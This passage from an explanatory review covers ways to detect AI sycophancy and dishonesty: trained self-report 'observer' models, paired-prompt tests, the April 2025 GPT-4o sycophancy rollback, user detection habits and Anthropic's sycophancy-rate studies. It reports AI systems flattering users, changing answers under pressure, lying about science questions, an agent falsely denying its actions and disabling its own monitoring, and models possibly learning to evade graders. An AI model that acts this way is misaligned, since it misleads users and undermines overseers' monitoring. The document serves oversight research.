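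They then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour it had not been trained on. The table gives each method's average AUROC when answering without reasoning first.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained on examples of honest answers | 0.864 |
| A larger outside model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
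| A model trained to interpret the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question to the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Giving the observer its own role accounts for 0.03 of the improvement. The lead over honesty training narrowed when the researchers also prompted the honesty-trained model to be completely honest, which raised its average to 0.884. The two methods then did equally well on four of the five tests, averaging 0.91. The observer's whole advantage came from the fifth test, which measured whether irrelevant consequences had shifted a numerical estimate. In one example, the assistant estimates the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, and the observer predicts what would happen if a high estimate triggered a donation to a bad cause.

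### The sycophancy test

The test for sycophancy shows how to check a self-report without knowing the right answer. It uses moral dilemmas from an online forum, such as whether it is wrong not to tip when collecting food. The researchers asked the assistant about each dilemma in three neutral wordings, five times each. They kept a dilemma only if at least four of the five answers to each wording agreed and all three wordings led to the same verdict. They then added a user opinion opposing that verdict and sampled five more answers. If at least four adopted the user's view, the case counted as sycophantic, and if at least four kept the original view, it counted as independent. They discarded the remaining cases.

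In the tipping case, the assistant said in 14 of 15 neutral answers that the person was not in the wrong. After the user expressed the opposite view, it agreed with the user in 4 of 5 answers. The observer saw one of these later replies and had to judge whether the assistant would have reached a different conclusion if the user had not given an opinion. Often the reply was only "yes" or "no", with no reasoning that could reveal the user's influence.

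On 1,500 such cases, half of them sycophantic, the observer had an AUROC of 0.863. On a set of 400 cases, asking the assistant a follow-up question gave an AUROC of 0.754, and the outside model had 0.697. The outside model could detect that the reply agreed with the user, but not whether the assistant would have given the same reply anyway.

This is a cleaner standard than a forum's verdict, because the assistant's other answers show whether the opinion made a difference. They don't show whether the change was a mistake, since the neutral answer may have been worse. The discarded cases, in which an opinion changes the answer only some of the time, are common in real conversations and probably harder to judge.

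### Outside models with the same training

An observer might do well because it has access to the assistant's internal computation, or only because it had 50,000 examples of how the assistant behaves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) calls the first idea the "privileged access hypothesis", which holds that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

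To test this, *Introspective Oversight* gave the same training examples to two larger outside models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super. Both did far worse than the observer, with Nemotron averaging 0.647. The paper's main text gives 0.684 for Inkling-Small, but its detailed results go no higher than 0.663.

These scores support the hypothesis, but something besides missing access seems to have lowered the outside models' scores. One of the five tests includes conversations in which the assistant falsely claims to be human or to have run code. A careful reader can spot this from the text, and the outside model in the main comparison scored 0.995 without special training. Inkling-Small and Nemotron, which were trained, scored between 0.52 and 0.63. They may have been weaker judges to begin with, or the training may have suited them badly. Testing them before and after the training would help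 to distinguish these explanations from a lack of access.

Training the observer also changed the assistant. When the researchers asked the new assistant the follow-up question, AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892, almost as high as the observer's 0.899 on the same assistant. The ability to report accurately may have carried over from the observer to the assistant, or the assistant's behaviour may have become easier to recognise. The outside model's score rose only from 0.828 to 0.848, which suggests that more recognisable behaviour is not the main reason.

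### Limits of the observer

The results come from a single model whose replies included no written reasoning, and the test for cheating on programming tasks had only 40 items. When the observer reasoned first and stated a probability, it did no better than the outside model, at 0.823 against 0.822. The observer also got only 63% of multiple-choice questions about what the assistant would say next right, compared with 71% for the activation-reading method. Nobody has yet tested the observer on a model with a deliberately hidden goal, where self-reports would be especially valuable but might be least reliable.

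The balanced tests don't reflect how rare some misbehaviour is. In one, the lies were cases where the assistant changed its answer to a science question after the user mentioned a harmful purpose. The researchers found 73 such lies and 3,983 honest answers, then kept only 73 of the honest ones. The observer's AUROC on this balanced set was 0.814. If, at some threshold, it caught 70% of the lies and wrongly flagged 20% of the honest answers, it would flag 51 lies and 797 honest answers on the full set, so only 6% of its flags would be correct.

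### Uniform answers and honest mistakes

A model can completely satisfy a consistency target by giving the same answer to everything, because its answers are compared only with each other. Targets based on reports about behaviour are harder to satisfy this way, because the reports can be checked against the behaviour. If an observer always denies sycophancy, removing the user's opinion from the prompt and sampling again will show when the denial is false.

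That advantage covers only what the assistant does, not whether its answers are true. In the test on science questions, the researchers counted an answer as honest if it matched what the assistant said without the harmful purpose, even if both answers were wrong. So if an accurate observer reports no problem, that is good evidence that the assistant didn't lie and wasn't unduly influenced, but hardly any evidence that its answer is true.

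Self-reports can also lose their value if developers train the assistant on them. The observer's reward depends on how well its reports match the assistant's measured behaviour, so a flattering report doesn't increase that reward. But if a developer rewarded the assistant whenever the observer found no fault, the assistant could earn the reward by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the observer can't recognise. *Introspective Oversight* therefore recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant.

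## Reports from deployed systems

Most of the tests so far used questions that researchers had chosen, and nobody acted on the answers. Companies and users can report what happens when people do act on them. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, reports that nearly 15% of ChatGPT conversations are about life advice, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that overly categorical advice can inflame a conflict.

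Field reports usually lack a control, because nobody knows what a different version of the model would have told the same user. They also include only the errors that somebody noticed, so they miss cases where a user followed bad advice without realising it was bad. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI developers hold most of the data on real use. Outside researchers can rely on the developers' analyses, which often address the developers' own questions, or on public datasets, which are skewed towards casual use.

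### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

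OpenAI published two explanations of why an update had made GPT‑4o sycophantic. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In the second, it added that the update had combined several changes, including changes to how it used user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

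The update had gone through OpenAI's usual review before its release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some said it felt slightly off |
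| Sycophancy test | Not part of the launch process | None |

The A/B test was weak evidence about sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the update had partly trained the model to win. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, flattery raises both the training reward and the test score.

The expert testers came closer to detecting the sycophancy. Some worried about the change in tone and style, but their testing did not explicitly identify the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision. The testers were right this time, but one case doesn't show how often such impressions are right. Holding back every update that felt slightly off to someone might block many good ones.

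OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give hands-on testing more weight. It would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results were good. The company also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. In its first account of the failure, it had promised to base training more on long-term satisfaction. OpenAI published these plans within days of the failure, too early to know whether they would work.

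### Whether a paired-prompt test would have caught it

A paired-prompt test, which compares answers with and without the user's opinion, might have indicated a problem. This is an inference, since neither account reports results from one.

The most useful test would have given the same prompts to the old and new models and compared how often each adopted the user's opinion. Suppose the old model did so in 20% of cases and the new one in 30%. With 300 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points, so the ten-point rise would be easy to detect. Running a few hundred prompts is little work for a release to 500 million people.

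The results would have depended on the choice of prompts. Questions about capital cities, for example, might have shown no change in a model whose main faults were encouraging anger and rash decisions. Scoring only the verdicts would also have missed extra praise, and comparing responses to prompts with and without an opinion would have missed flattery that appeared in both.

Testing in an empty conversation might also have understated the problem. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested other models with two weeks of real conversation history from 38 users. Models were generally more likely to affirm users too readily when they had this context. Stored user profiles had the largest effect, increasing this behavior by 45% in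 Gemini 2.5 Pro. One model became more sycophantic even when the added context was synthetic.

A flag would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on it, and the company had already chosen to trust the A/B test over one warning. OpenAI would probably have found a measured rise in sycophancy harder to dismiss than a tester's feeling, but it would still have had to weigh that rise against evidence that users liked the model.

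### How users detect sycophancy

Users have developed their own checks. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. In January 2026, they searched it with 73 keywords and kept 3,600 posts from the second half of 2025 and about 140,000 comments. The posts and comments came from 54,014 users. They read selected discussions closely to identify themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

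Many users looked for stock praise, such as a reply that opened by calling an ordinary question "phenomenal". Such praise is easy to spot, but it is a matter of style, not evidence of an error. A model can stop using those words and still agree with everything.

Other users tested the model with material they already understood. One person building a start-up proposed ideas with deliberately weak business logic and reported that ChatGPT supported them all. This test has a label, because the user knew the ideas were bad. It can show that the model's praise is uninformative on that subject, but not whether the next idea, which the user believes in, is good.

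Two of the techniques need no known answer. Some users compared ChatGPT's reply with a web search, a book, or the reply Claude or Gemini gave to the same prompt. Others asked the same question in different ways and looked for contradictions. One user suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general, instead of saying you felt ill after eating one and had read about allergies. The neutral question may produce a more balanced reply, but it omits a symptom a good adviser would want to know about.

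Users' comparisons of a model over time are less dependable. One commenter remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic, but the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy came out in late April. The commenter may have meant an earlier version or misremembered. Few users keep the old replies needed to check.

Noshin and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users tend to be younger, more Western and more familiar with technology than the general population, and that their findings may not apply to other chatbots. The accounts are also self-selected, because a user has to suspect sycophancy, care enough to write about it and use words that match the search. The sample therefore omits users who were flattered without recognising it, the group a tester would most like to count. The researchers also didn't have the original conversations, so they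 couldn't check whether a user who complained of sycophancy had received a fair answer.

The study therefore can't estimate how often ChatGPT was sycophantic. Using word lists, it found positive sentiment about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the discussions, and serious concern in about 9%. Some people valued the model's support during trauma or isolation. Complaints alone would be a poor way to detect sycophancy in this group, since users who welcome constant agreement have little reason to report it.

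### Sycophancy rates in conversations with Claude

A developer can look for sycophancy in conversations that nobody complained about. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from separate users. In roughly 38,000 of these, the user wanted advice on what to do in their own life. An automated grader judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

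The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of these, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

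Anthropic attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, 25%, partly to pushback. Users objected to Claude's replies in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all domains, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But more frequent pushback explains little of the gap. If those two rates applied to relationship conversations, the overall rate there would be about 11%, not 25%. Anthropic also mentions one-sided accounts, which may matter more.

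The difference between 18% and 9% is also partly due to the grading rules. Claude can fail to keep its position only if the user challenges it, so it has an extra way to fail in conversations with pushback.

To protect privacy, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. Staff refined its instructions and checked a small number of its verdicts by hand, using conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. People who press that button may differ from those who don't, so the grader may not be as accurate on other conversations. Goel and colleagues also found that models give higher marks to similar models, which is another reason to treat the grader's verdicts with caution.

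Even modest grading errors could change the result. Suppose the grader catches 60% of sycophantic conversations. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the others, a measured rate of 9% means the true rate is about 7%. If it wrongly flags only 1%, the true rate is about 14%. The ranking of domains is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, unless the grader is much less accurate on some subjects than on others.

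Anthropic used what it had learned about pushback to write artificial relationship conversations for training. It then tested newer models on real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice and also improved in other domains. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after pushback. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

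Anthropic accepts that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. The choice of conversations may also favour newer models. An older model that gave a sycophantic reply partly by chance might also do better on a second attempt. A Claude model graded the replies during training and automated graders scored the final test, so the new models could have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that automated graders detect.

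### Rare cases and satisfied users

A larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for more serious harm. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the model could distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. It found severe potential for such harm in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, with much higher rates in personal areas such as relationships. In some cases, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote whole personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

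After a filter removed purely technical conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining one on scales from "none" to "severe". Anthropic then compared the ratings with human labels. Anthropic describes similar checks in the appendix to another usage study, where it compared Claude's verdicts with those of human raters, including verdicts on whether Claude had pushed back. Such checks matter most for rare problems like these, because a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

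Users gave higher approval ratings to the conversations with more potential for harm. This finding comes from another company's product, but the same pattern misled OpenAI in 2025.

### False denials and undetected risk

Companies also report on agents, which carry out tasks and then tell the user what they did. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that falsely denied what it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Confession training is meant to prevent such denials. Field reports can't show how common the denials are, because they include only the ones that somebody discovered.

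The same month, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had ruled the danger out. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A clean result from those methods therefore gives only limited reassurance, as does a clean result from any check that may miss many errors.

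The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.
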